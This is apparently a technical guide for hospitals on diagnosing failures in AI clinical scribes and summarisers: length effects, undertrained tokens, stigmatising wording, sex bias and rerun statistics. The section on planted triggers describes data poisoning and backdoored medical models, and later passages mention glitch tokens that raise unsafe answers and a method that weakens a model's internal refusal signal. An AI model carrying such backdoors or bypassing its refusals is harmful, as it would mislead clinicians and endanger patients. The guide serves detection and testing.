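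These figures come from only five discharge summaries. The models were also supposed to rephrase the notes, not summarise them, and Llama may have condensed the long notes rather than failed to read them. Broader evidence suggests that rephrasing notes in parts preserves detail. Liu, Soni and Nguyen trained software to assign diagnosis codes from the discharge summaries of 122,278 patients. The software did markedly worse on summaries that the models had rephrased whole than on the originals, but rephrasing them in parts removed much of the gap.

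Splitting the input works less well when the answer depends on events far apart in time. Xiang and colleagues had models summarise each pregnancy seven days at a time, adding new records to the previous summary, so a fact lost from one summary was unavailable to all later ones. On questions that needed evidence from different times, accuracy was 4.8 points lower than when the models read the full history at once.

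### Long drafts that drift from the source

A model can also become less accurate as its own draft gets longer. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided long summaries of Wikipedia articles into fifths and scored how well the source supported the facts in each. With 8,000-token inputs, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.69 and 0.76 in the first four fifths and 0.61 in the last. Mistral 7B's scores did not decline consistently.

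Yang and colleagues found a possible explanation in the models' attention. Llama's attention to its own earlier text was nearly four times as high when writing the last sentence as when writing the first or middle sentence, while Mistral's changed little. This is only a correlation in a few models. Summarising the source in parts and merging the results raised Llama's score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75 on articles of 7,000 tokens.

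The decline at the end of short summaries was about the same for inputs of 1,000 and 8,000 tokens. In the experiments with long summaries, the permitted length was up to 30% of the input, so longer inputs also allowed longer drafts. A hospital that records only input length could attribute an error to the length of the record when the length of the draft caused it. The experiments used encyclopaedia articles, research papers and government reports, so they don't establish how often this happens in clinical notes.

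*Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) compared two older Claude models on five simulated ward rounds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes averaged 535 words and omitted 21.6% of the items physicians had listed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's notes averaged 1,094 words and omitted 9.3%, but unsupported statements rose from 1.3% to 3.9% of the items.

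Across all ten notes, longer ones had fewer omissions (correlation −0.83), mainly because the newer model wrote more and omitted less. Among the newer model's five notes, longer ones had more unsupported statements (correlation 0.90, P = 0.04), but an exact two-sided test of a rank correlation of 0.90 with five notes gives P = 0.08. Verma and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and suspect that the note template caused some of the unsupported statements. The template had headings for most organ systems, and the models sometimes filled in sections nobody had discussed. One note attributed a patient's anaemia to critical illness, although the team had never mentioned a cause.

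### Plotting failures and estimating a threshold

A hospital should measure length in tokens, using the tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) of the model that writes the drafts. Word counts can be badly misleading. The Finnish records reached 5,508 words and 26,739 tokens. At the rate typical of English, 5,508 words would be only about 7,400 tokens, which would fit into a window of 8,192.

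For each draft, the hospital needs the length of the original record, the length of the text the model received, the number of parts, and the length of the draft. A difference between the first two lengths is direct evidence that the software cut something.

Reviewers can then group the drafts by input length and calculate the failure rate in each group. The following invented figures show what they might find if they checked 3,000 hospital summaries for serious omissions.

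| Input length in tokens | Summaries with a serious omission | Log-likelihood of a step at the start of the band |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 | 5 of 500 | – |
| 4,000 to 7,999 | 4 of 500 | −273.1 |
| 8,000 to 11,999 | 6 of 500 | −270.3 |
| 12,000 to 15,999 | 9 of 500 | −268.4 |
| 16,000 to 19,999 | 15 of 500 | −268.2 |
| 20,000 or more | 16 of 500 | −271.8 |

The last column comes from a model with one failure rate below a threshold and another above it. For each possible threshold, the reviewers count the failures *x* among the *n* summaries on each side, calculate the rate *p* = *x*/*n*, and add up

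*x* ln *p* + (*n* − *x*) ln(1 − *p*)

for the two sides. The result is the log-likelihood, and the threshold with the highest value fits best. Here it is 16,000 tokens, with a failure rate of 1.2% below and 3.1% above.

The fit at 12,000 is almost as good. As a rough rule, any threshold whose fit is within about two units of the best fit is plausible, which leaves 12,000 and 16,000. Reviewers can check this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples of patients from the data, with repeats allowed, and estimating the threshold in each. They should report the range of plausible thresholds as well as the best one.

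There may be no threshold. A smooth curve, with the failure rate rising by about a third from each band to the next, fits these figures slightly better than the best step. The data therefore can't show whether the input was cut off at the context window or the model gradually overlooked more facts as inputs got longer. Checking whether the omitted facts were in the text the model received would be more useful than fitting more curves.

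Because reviewers choose the threshold to fit the data, they should test it on drafts set aside beforehand. If the true rates are 1.2% and 3.1%, a test with 500 summaries on each side of the threshold has only about an even chance of finding a significant difference at the 0.05 level. With 1,000 on each side, the chance is just over 80%.

All the drafts for one patient should be in the same set, because their errors may be related. Among 240 pregnancies with two questions each, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the second question correctly 61.4% of the time if it had answered the first correctly, and 48.8% of the time if it had not. Xiang and colleagues found smaller differences in the same direction for the other models in this comparison.

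### Longer records and sicker patients

A length threshold can predict failures in new drafts even if length doesn't cause them. Patients with long records tend to be sicker, take more drugs and have more facts for a summary to omit. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of omitting each critical fact, whatever the length of the record. A summary of a record with 20 critical facts then has a 2.0% chance of at least one omission. With 100 critical facts, the chance is 9.5%, almost five times as high, even though the model is no more likely to omit any given fact.

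Reviewers can remove this effect by dividing the number of omitted critical facts by the number of critical facts in the source. They should count a repeated fact once, because an allergy copied into 12 daily notes is still one allergy. They should also exclude routine details. A summary of a month in hospital has to omit more of these than a summary of two days, so counting them would raise the share of facts omitted for longer stays even if every summary were perfect.

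An automated list of important facts can make this count practical, but the result depends on which facts are considered important. According to the labels that Lin and colleagues used to train *OmitEHR*, clinicians' summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the source sentences and indirectly reflected another 30.5%. Including both groups makes the denominator about six times as large as including only the first. Using only the 100 sentences that the finished tool checks would leave out many of the facts in the longest records.

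Dividing by the number of facts doesn't account for other differences between patients. A sicker patient may have more complicated facts, more changes of treatment and more conflicting notes. The hospital can compare long and short records among patients with similar numbers of drugs, diagnoses and days in hospital, or include these numbers in a regression model. But if nearly all the sickest patients have long records, there will be few short ones to compare them with, and statistical adjustment can't make up for that.

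### Changing the length of one record

The most direct way to separate the effect of a record's length from that of the patient's illness is to change the length without changing the facts about the patient. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci did this with 300 hospital admissions in their study of note bloat, the build-up of redundant text in a record. They inserted extra notes until these made up between 5% and 50% of the final record, which doubled its original length at 50%. The extra notes were AI-written summaries of earlier notes, passages copied from them, or standard template text, and all three types had the same length and position.

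Inserting copied passages or template text into the record barely changed the quality of Gemma-4-26B's hospital-course summaries, but inserting AI-written summaries made them worse. When the inserted text made up half the record, accuracy ratings averaged 0.43 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale with AI summaries than with template text. This difference is about half the usual variation between runs, but all seven models in the experiment produced summaries less similar to the clinicians' versions when the record contained AI summaries. Rewording the copied passages with AI made almost no difference. The harm therefore came from the content of the AI summaries, not from the extra length or the AI's wording.

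The result doesn't rule out rare failures, because average scores can hide them. In the other experiment, even the unconfirmed diagnoses didn't detectably change the overall quality scores.

A hospital looking for a particular omission should therefore test whether summaries still include a known fact as the record gets longer. It could take a record of 6,000 tokens that mentions a clindamycin allergy, add template text to reach 9,000, 12,000, 15,000 and 18,000 tokens, and generate several summaries at each length. It should also repeat the test with the allergy near the beginning, in the middle and near the end. The extra text must not contain new clinical facts. Notes from another patient would introduce other drugs and diagnoses, and the test would then measure the effect of confusing content as well as length.

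If the allergy appears in every summary up to 12,000 tokens and in none from 15,000, the software is probably cutting off part of the record. If it is missing from one summary in 20, then three, then six as the records get longer, the model is more likely receiving the entry but leaving it out. If it appears at every length, extra text alone probably isn't the cause, and reviewers should look for contradictory entries. Detecting a failure that affects only 1% of long inputs would still take several hundred records.

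The hospital can also take a long record whose summary omitted the allergy and remove the repeated or irrelevant notes. If the new summary includes the allergy, the shorter length may have helped, or the removed notes may have contained something confusing. To find out which, the hospital can replace those notes with template text of the same length. If the allergy is missing again, length is the likely cause, but if it still appears, the problem was probably the content of the removed notes.

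## Testing whether particular words or passages set off biased output

If a failure persists after a hospital shortens the input, something in the text itself may be triggering it. Four kinds of trigger are plausible, but the evidence that they affect clinical notes varies widely.

| Trigger | What the note might look like | Where researchers have shown an effect |
|---|---|---|
| A token the model rarely met in training | A name or code comes out garbled or replaced | General text only |
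| A passage repeated by copy and paste | The draft strays from the source, or gives a repeated remark too much weight | General text, with one token repeated hundreds of times |
| Words about the patient's sex, race, illness or drug use | Needs sound less serious, or facts are missing | Real care records for sex, invented cases for stigmatising words |
| A trigger planted in the training data | Normal until the trigger occurs | Medical models with planted falsehoods, but no trigger word |

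No published study appears to show a repeated rare token triggering biased language in real notes. Kellogg and colleagues describe this happening in a hypothetical hospital.

"Biased" is also too vague a term for reviewers to count, so a hospital can count stigmatising words, symptoms or needs that the draft describes as less serious than the source does, and facts that drafts leave out more often for one group of patients. Unequal omissions are hard to notice in ordinary review because someone reading a woman's summary can't tell whether the model would have kept the missing fact for a man. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians commented on 147 AI summaries and identified 46 omissions but only one case of bias.

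### Tokens the model rarely met in training

Developers usually build a tokenizer's vocabulary separately from the model, often using different text. A string that is common in the tokenizer's text but almost absent from the model's training text gets its own token, although the model learns hardly anything about it. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", an online username.

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, showed how to find such tokens. A model represents each token by a list of numbers that training adjusts. In many models, the numbers for an unseen token stay close to their starting values or shrink towards zero. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by signs like these, then prompted each model to repeat the most suspicious 2%. The tokens that a model failed to repeat typically made up 0.1% to 1% of its vocabulary.

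Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, used a broader definition. They asked ten open models to repeat and spell every token in their vocabularies and to count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of tokens failed at least one test. Some failed only the counting test, which hardly matters for a clinical note. Copying does matter, and on inputs containing a sample of the failed tokens, five models copied the text correctly 39.5% of the time. Dividing the same characters into different tokens raised the rate to 65.7%, so the original division caused many of the errors.

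In a clinical note, the most likely result is a garbled or substituted name, which is a distortion rather than bias. Other effects are possible. Models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of harmful requests that contained failed tokens, compared with 6.1% after the tokens were changed. But Tang and colleagues did not test clinical text.

Rare words are usually not made of rare tokens. A tokenizer splits an unfamiliar drug name into pieces that also occur in other words, so the pieces appear often in training data. The word "null" is common in computer code, so it has probably appeared often too. If a scribe omits it from a test result, the unusual phrasing is a more likely cause than the token. Product names, database fields and headings that software has run together without spaces are more likely to contain rare tokens. In one example from Tang and colleagues, a model mistook "fortawesome", the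 name of an icon library, for a game about building forts. It answered correctly when the name contained a space.

### Passages repeated by copy and paste

Medical records are full of repeated text. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) cites a study of 23,630 inpatient notes in which clinicians wrote only 18% of the text themselves, while 46% was copied and 36% came from templates.

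Language models asked to repeat one word many times can start to produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the unusually high attention that models normally give to the first token of an input. An early layer marks that token, and a later one amplifies it. When one token occurs hundreds of times in a row, the early layer cannot distinguish the copies from a first token and marks them too. The copies then receive so much attention that the output departs from the task. Yona and colleagues found this mechanism in Llama 2 and similar patterns in other open models.

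A copied paragraph contains many different tokens, so this explanation does not directly apply. The nearest equivalent in a medical record may be a long row of dashes or an imported table that repeats one value in hundreds of cells. When Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci padded hospital records with copied passages, the average quality of the summaries barely changed.

A model can also introduce repetition of its own. In an example from *BioMamba*, a small model completing a note that described the heart as "RRR" (regular rate and rhythm) also wrote "RRR" under the lungs and abdomen. This is a single case, and the model was not a deployed documentation tool.

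The content of a repeated passage may matter more than the repetition. *Detecting stigmatizing language with large language models* warns that clinicians can copy a stigmatising term from one note to the next. One doctor's remark about "drug-seeking" could appear in twelve daily notes, and a model might treat it as twelve independent judgements. This is a conjecture, but a hospital can test it by deleting eleven of the copies and running the model again.

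AI scribes may reduce copying. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments, found less copied-forward text in AI-assisted notes. It did not assess whether those notes were accurate.

### Stigmatising words in drafts and signed notes

Stigmatising language can express disapproval of a patient, doubt about their symptoms or a stereotype. "Non-compliant", "poor historian" and "drug addict" are common examples. Word choice can affect care even when the facts are the same. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* reports that "substance abuser" provokes more negative attitudes among clinicians than "substance use disorder" and makes appropriate treatment less likely.

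Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, searched for 251 stigmatizing terms in 66,297 note sections from outpatient clinics of the University of California, Irvine. Two commercial scribes had drafted the sections, and clinicians had edited them. At least one term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians removed 4,014 mentions and added 7,253. "Drunk" and "unpleasant" were among the most common deletions, and "unreliable" and "poor historian" were among the most common additions.

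Many of the mentions may be harmless. "Control" and "failure" account for 42% of those in the drafts, and a word list cannot distinguish "failure to take medication" from "heart failure". The list also caught "non-alcoholic", part of the name of a liver disease. The 21.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often scribes write something stigmatising. The increase after editing is more informative because Zhou and colleagues applied the same list to both versions, but clinicians also added many ambiguous words, such as "states" and "control".

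Zhou and colleagues also did not compare the drafts with the consultations, so the study doesn't show where the words in the drafts came from. A scribe that records a patient's own statement that he was drunk may be working correctly. They did not compare groups of patients either, so the results don't show whether the scribes used these words more often for some groups than for others.

### Stigmatising words in the source

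Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested whether stigmatising words influence a model that reads them. They wrote neutral descriptions of invented patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They replaced up to 21 passages in each description with stigmatising versions, without changing the clinical facts. For example, a patient who "still has 10/10 pain" became one who "is insisting" that his pain is still a 10. Nine models chose among four treatment options for each version. The researchers repeated this with 128 combinations of demographic details, such as name, age, sex and race.

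A single stigmatising sentence shifted the models' choices towards less intensive treatment, and more sentences shifted them further. Phrases that cast doubt on the patient's symptoms shifted them most. Stigmatising wording had a much larger effect than demographic details. More extensive reasoning reduced the shift but did not eliminate it. Having the model first rewrite the description in neutral language helped less, which is a reason to be cautious about using a model to filter biased input.

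These were multiple-choice decisions, so they don't show that a summary of the same text would play down the pain. Huang and colleagues also gave the most comprehensive treatment the highest score, though that treatment would not suit every patient in a real clinic.

The more immediate risk for a documentation tool is that it copies the phrase. A summary that repeats "is insisting" agrees with the source, so an LLM judge that checks for unsupported statements is unlikely to flag it. The next clinician then reads the doubt implied by the phrase along with the fact.

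### Records that differ only in the patient's sex

A paired comparison can directly reveal unequal omissions: researchers change only a demographic detail in a record, then compare summaries of the two versions. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, did this with 617 descriptions of older people's care needs from a London local authority, each 200 to 500 words long. A language model rewrote each description as if the person were the opposite sex, and software checked that the two versions had matching sentence and word counts. Rickman excluded records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

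Four models then summarised both versions at six length settings. Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure. Gemma, a Google model also from 2024, used 15,065 terms about physical health for men and 14,391 for women, and 3,623 terms about mental health for men and 3,351 for women. Gemma also described men as having a "complex" history more often than it did women, and used the word "disabled" 18 times for men and once for women.

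The average difference in physical-health terms is small, about one extra term in every five or six summaries, but individual pairs could differ much more. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's version mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Another summary described a man as unable to access the community, while the woman's version described her as able to manage her daily activities.

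Rickman also checked whether Gemma had invented diagnoses for the men. Across all four models, a search for 54 medical terms found 18 hallucinated mentions in about 1.6 million opportunities. The differences therefore came mainly from facts missing from the women's summaries. Rickman did not test whether these differences would change anyone's care, but social workers use such descriptions to judge how urgently a person needs help.

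The results for these two models may not apply to other tools or tasks. Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias in Llama 3's summaries of Wikipedia content, so even Llama 3 might do worse elsewhere. A hospital therefore has to test its own tool on its own records.

Suppose it creates 300 pairs from records that mention severe pain and checks whether each summary mentions the pain. In 274 pairs, the two summaries agree, so these pairs give no evidence about the direction of any bias. In 20, only the man's summary mentions the pain, and in 6, only the woman's does. If sex made no difference, these 26 pairs should split about evenly, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 6 would be 0.009. The model's output also varies between runs, but this random variation should favour neither sex.

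The same method works for race, age or a diagnosis, as long as the change doesn't alter the relevant medical facts. Changing "depression" to "diabetes" removes a stigma but also changes which facts a good summary should contain.

### Triggers planted in training data

Someone who can alter a model's training data can cause the model to make errors. They can add false or misleading text, which is called data poisoning, or teach the model to misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, which is called a backdoor attack. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* warns that such changes can remain undetected until the model is in use. An AI scribe with a backdoor might write normal notes for months but leave out a symptom whenever the trigger appears.

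The medical evidence comes from experiments that planted falsehoods in models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them rose by 4.8%, but scores on standard language tests did not change. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports that changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, was enough to insert incorrect biomedical facts. The model still performed well on other biomedical tasks.

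Both experiments used planted false facts rather than a trigger word, and neither tested AI scribes. But the results show that a model can score well on tests and still contain planted errors. Hospitals may also know little about how a model was made. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* notes that models learn mainly from public data and that clinical researchers often reuse models shared by others.

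Randomly reviewing notes is unlikely to expose a backdoor whose trigger is a phrase that clinicians almost never use. A hospital can look for such a backdoor only after a failure, by examining what the affected inputs have in common.

### Searching flagged inputs for a shared word

The search starts with the exact text the model received, because a capital letter or missing space can produce a different token. Software lists the tokens and short phrases in each input, then compares how often each one occurs in inputs whose drafts reviewers flagged and in the rest. An input should count only once for each token it contains, so that one note with 200 repetitions doesn't dominate the result.

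Suppose a token occurs in 0.1% of all inputs but in 3 of the 12 flagged ones. If it has nothing to do with the failure, the probability of finding it in at least three is about

C(12, 3) × 0.001³ = 220 × 0.000000001,

or 2 in 10 million. After a Bonferroni correction for 50,000 tokens, the probability is 0.011, which still seems convincing.

That figure assumes 12 unrelated inputs of ordinary length. The table shows what happens to it under other conditions.

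| Condition | Probability for this token | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 12 unrelated inputs, 50,000 tokens tested | 0.0000002 | 0.011 |
| 12 unrelated inputs, 262,144 tokens tested | 0.0000002 | 0.057 |
| Flagged inputs about three times as long as the rest, 50,000 tokens tested | 0.000006 | 0.29 |
| All three inputs with the token from one patient, 50,000 tokens tested | 0.01 | 1 |

The largest vocabulary that Tang and colleagues tested had 262,144 tokens. Testing that many would push the corrected probability just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Including two- and three-word phrases could add many more tests. The hospital can drop tokens that occur in only one input, because a single occurrence can never be strong evidence. It has to do this before looking at which inputs were flagged.

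A longer input is more likely to contain any given word. If flagged inputs are three times as long as the others, a harmless rare token might occur in 0.3% of them, which makes three occurrences much less surprising. The hospital should therefore compare flagged inputs with unflagged ones of similar length.

The most serious problem arises when the three notes belong to one patient. They probably share a surname, an address, several diagnoses and pages of copied text, so they are close to a single observation. The 12 flagged notes then come from at most 10 patients, one of whom has the token. If the token occurs in the records of 0.1% of patients, the chance that at least one of the 10 has it is about 1%. Among 50,000 tokens, hundreds could pass that test by coincidence, and the search might well return the patient's surname as the trigger.

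Counting patients instead of notes avoids this error. Rickman took a similar precaution when comparing words in the summaries. A word counted as different only if it passed both a test on total counts, corrected for the number of words, and an analysis that accounted for the document it came from.

The search also cannot show which word matters when several tend to occur together. If "methadone" seems to trigger a failure, "opioid", "clinic" and "dependence" may appear on the list too. The real cause could be something outside the text, such as background noise in the clinic where these patients are seen.

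The flags can be biased too. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* warns that an automated detector may flag some groups of patients too often. A search would then find words that influence the detector, even if the scribe's notes are unbiased. Rickman found a similar fault in a program that scores how positive or negative a text is. The program gave different scores to original records that differed only in sex, so Rickman excluded it before comparing the summaries. A hospital can test its own detector in the same way.

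The search works best for rare words with a strong effect. If a word occurs in 20% of inputs and doubles the failure rate, it should appear in about 4 of 12 flagged inputs, compared with 2.4 if it had no effect. Chance alone produces 4 or more about one time in five, so the search would miss the word. A paired comparison is a much better way to test common words such as "female".

When a word does stand out, the hospital should test that word alone on the next set of flagged inputs.

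### Shortening an input to find the trigger

A search needs several flagged inputs, but a hospital can also look for a trigger in just one by removing text step by step until only the smallest passage that still causes the failure remains. Software engineers call this delta debugging and use it to find the part of a file that crashes a program.

Suppose a patient's record mentions pain of 10 out of 10, but the hospital summary calls it "some discomfort". Reviewers could proceed as follows:

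1. They define the failure as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the summary describes the pain as less than severe. They keep the original pain entry in every version of the record, because without it the model would have nothing to play down.
2. They divide the rest of the record into halves and run the tool on each. If the failure persists with one half, they discard the other and divide again.
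3. If the failure disappears with both halves, it may depend on passages in each. They restore the full text, divide it into smaller parts and remove one part at a time. They leave out any part whose removal does not stop the failure.
4. They finish when removing any remaining sentence makes the failure disappear, then do the same with phrases and words.

The reviewers might be left with the pain entry and a sentence from an old note that describes the patient as "narcotic dependent". If there is a single trigger, halving an input of 8,000 tokens down to one token takes only about 13 rounds, with at most two versions to test in each round. Two triggers far apart in the record can take many more rounds.

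Reviewers need to run each version several times, because a model that fails only some of the time may produce a sound draft by chance. If they run each half of the text only once, they could discard the half that contains the trigger.

Cutting the text can also create new errors. Removing "no" from "no history of drug use" reverses its meaning, so reviewers should remove whole sentences before they try single words. They should also judge each draft against the shortened record, since the cut may have removed the support for a statement in the draft. If removing either half makes the failure disappear, the cause may be the record's length, which they can check with the template-text test described earlier.

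The smallest passage found may not be the only trigger, because dividing the record differently might reveal another sentence with the same effect. Huang and colleagues instead started with neutral text and added stigmatising sentences. A hospital can similarly insert the suspected sentence into other patients' records and check whether the failure recurs.

Small changes to the passage can then help identify the kind of trigger. If adding a space or changing a capital letter stops the failure, the token is a likely cause. If deleting all but one copy of a repeated phrase stops it, repetition probably matters. If the failure continues after a change of spelling but stops when "narcotic dependent" becomes "takes opioids for pain", the wording is the more likely cause. A meaningless string that causes the same error in unrelated records could be an undertrained token or a planted trigger. The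 hospital probably can't tell which, because that may require access to the model's weights or training data, and often only the developer has both.

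## Confirming the cause with reruns and checking the repair

A phrase that is unusually common in flagged inputs may not be causing the errors. Suppose most records containing "narcotic dependent" come from one pain clinic, whose template puts pain scores in a table that the documentation tool misreads. Summaries of these records would understate the patients' pain, and a search would pick out the phrase, even though removing it would change nothing. Collecting more past notes wouldn't help much in identifying the cause, because the phrase and the table nearly always occur together.

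A rerun can separate the effect of the phrase "narcotic dependent" from that of the table. The hospital takes one stored record, replaces the phrase with "takes opioids for pain" and leaves the table unchanged. If the tool repeatedly understates the pain when run on the original record but not on the altered one, the phrase contributes to the failure, at least in that record.

### Changing one feature

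The rerun should start from the exact text the model received, because a tool that fetches the record again may pick up newer notes, and some prompts include the day's date. The model version, prompt and settings have to stay the same. Alternating between the original and altered inputs on the same day also helps, because if the vendor changes the model partway through, the change affects both.

Rerunning a scribe from its stored transcript tests only the language model, so the hospital has to start from audio to test speech recognition as well. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, generated spoken versions of the same verified transcripts in seven accents, covering every combination of doctor and patient accents. Because the words stayed the same, any consistent difference between the notes had to come from the voices. According to *Clinical AI Scribes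 Face Speech Variability Test*, a news summary of the results, total errors did not differ significantly between accents, but the scribe was much less accurate with phonological impairment, a disorder in which speakers drop or swap sounds. A comparison of total errors could still miss a rare error that only one accent triggers.

Even an edit that preserves meaning can change the output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reworded 309 harmful requests 25 times each, generally without changing their meaning. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A hospital that swaps one phrase to test whether it caused an error should also try an irrelevant edit of similar size, such as rewording a sentence about the patient's housing. If that also stops the error, the tool is sensitive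 to small edits on this record, and the phrase may not be the specific cause.

Graders should not know which input produced each draft. In *A comparative analysis of AI scribes versus human*, three Australian GPs watched a video of each consultation and then rated the notes without knowing whether software or a person had written them. Blinding is harder in a rerun, because a grader who reads the altered source can see what changed. Reviewers can avoid this by asking graders a question they can answer from the draft alone, such as whether it describes the pain as severe, and by masking the suspected phrase wherever it appears in a draft.

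An LLM judge can do the grading, but *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) warns that the judge's verdicts vary between runs. The hospital should have the judge grade a sample of drafts twice to measure this variation.

### Repeating each version

One run of each version is not enough, because the same input can produce different drafts. Developers can reduce this variation by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token, but even a temperature of 0 doesn't always remove it. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026), three models each wrote 120 exercise plans at that setting. All 120 of GPT-4.1's plans were different, compared with 84 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 33 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. One likely cause is that servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes how tiny rounding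 errors add up.

A hospital may be unable to control the variation between reruns. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026), a study of removing identifying details from notes, used models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The interface offered no way to set a seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the temperature setting.

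Setting a model's temperature to 0 can make every run identical when the model runs on a hospital's own computers. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, found this with the small models they ran locally, so they used higher temperatures to study variation. A hospital investigating a failure should do its reruns with the live tool's settings, even if other settings would give tidier results.

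Most differences between runs are only in wording, but some change the patient's care. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two models 50 tasks in a simulated record system, such as ordering a test, and ran each task five times with identical inputs. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order in 43 tasks. In 26 of these, it placed an order in some runs but not others, and in 28, the orders differed between runs in clinical content, such as a code or a dose. The benchmark still marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks.

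Bellibatlu and colleagues tested small models placing orders and do not claim that the rates apply elsewhere. But a test of a documentation tool could also miss such differences if it recorded only an overall score, so the hospital should record whether each draft contains the allergy or the correct dose. It should also report the share of runs that fail, because the chance of at least one failure rises with the number of runs.

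The number of runs needed depends on how often the failure occurs on that input. If it appears in 5% of runs, the formula used earlier for notes gives 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Showing that an edit removes the failure takes more runs. If both versions are run equally often and only the original fails, 5 failures give a p-value of about 0.06 and 6 give about 0.03.

| Failures per run on the original input | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one | Runs of each version for an 80% chance of a significant difference, if the edit removes the failure |
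|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | About 40 |
| 5% | 59 | About 160 |
| 1% | 299 | About 790 |

Reruns mostly take computing time, and if the question is whether the word "clindamycin" appears, software can do much of the grading too.

### Paired inputs and McNemar's test

Hundreds of reruns of one record show what happens with that record. To find out whether the phrase matters in other records, the hospital needs to test many of them, each in two versions that differ only in the phrase.

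Suppose it runs 100 such pairs, with one draft per version and one record per patient. In 82 pairs, both drafts are sound. In 4 pairs both fail, so something other than the phrase must be enough to cause the failure in those records. In 12 pairs only the version with the phrase fails, and in 2 only the version without it does. McNemar's test, which also underlies the earlier comparison of men's and women's summaries, uses only those last 14 pairs. If the phrase had no effect, each would be a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 is

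*p* = 2 × [C(14, 0) + C(14, 1) + C(14, 2)] / 2¹⁴ = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384 = 0.013.

The factor of 2 allows for an equally uneven split in the other direction. This is the exact version of the test, which is safer than the usual approximation when there are few pairs.

The tool failed on 16 records with the phrase and 6 without it, a difference of 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3 to 17. The p-value doesn't measure the size of this effect. The test can't reach the 0.05 level with fewer than six pairs in which the tool fails on only one version of the record, even if it fails on the same version each time. If the phrase causes a failure in only 1% of records, 100 pairs will probably be too few.

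Running each version five times shows more reliably how often it fails on each record, but the sample is still 100 pairs, not 500. For each patient, the hospital can record which version failed more often, then leave out the ties and apply the same test. Bellibatlu and colleagues likewise compared tasks rather than individual runs when they tested the effect of temperature.

### Testing whether tasks share the failure

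Kellogg and colleagues recommend keeping a database of example inputs from every task, so that staff can check whether a failure found in one task also occurs in the others. The hospital can use these inputs to repeat the paired test for each task, with that task's own prompt and software. The figures below are invented and use 100 pairs per task.

| Task | Fails only with the phrase | Fails only without it | Exact p-value |
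|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 12 | 2 | 0.013 |
| Hospital summaries | 10 | 1 | 0.012 |
| Discharge instructions | 3 | 3 | 1.0 |
| All three together | 25 | 6 | 0.0009 |

Visit notes and hospital summaries account for all of the imbalance in the combined result, so it doesn't show that all three tasks share the failure. The p-values for those two tasks remain below 0.05 after being multiplied by three to correct for testing three tasks, which is good evidence that the phrase affects both.

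For discharge instructions, the estimated effect is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 percentage points fewer failures to 5 points more, so the phrase might still cause a failure in one leaflet out of 30. The hospital could run more pairs, or apply the repair there too, provided it tests the repair separately on discharge instructions.

### Failures too rare for plain repetition

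If a failure occurs in 1 of 10,000 runs on an input, about 30,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At two cents a draft, that costs $600, which is affordable if software can recognise the failure. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of about two takes more runs, because it requires around ten failures, or 100,000 runs, and no clinician could grade that many drafts.

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making the failure more common and then correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues do this by sampling from an altered copy of the model. For hallucinations, they compare the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes as it processes text) in responses with and without invented facts. They then add the difference to the model's activity while it writes, which makes it invent facts more often. For harmful requests, they weaken the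 internal signal associated with refusing.

Each response *x* then receives a weight. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write it, *q*(*x*) the probability that the altered model would, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate from *k* responses is

(1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*).

If 100 of 500 drafts from an altered model omit the word "null", and each of those 100 is 2,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original, each gets a weight of 1/2,000. The original model's estimated omission rate is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 drafts from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including even one such omission.

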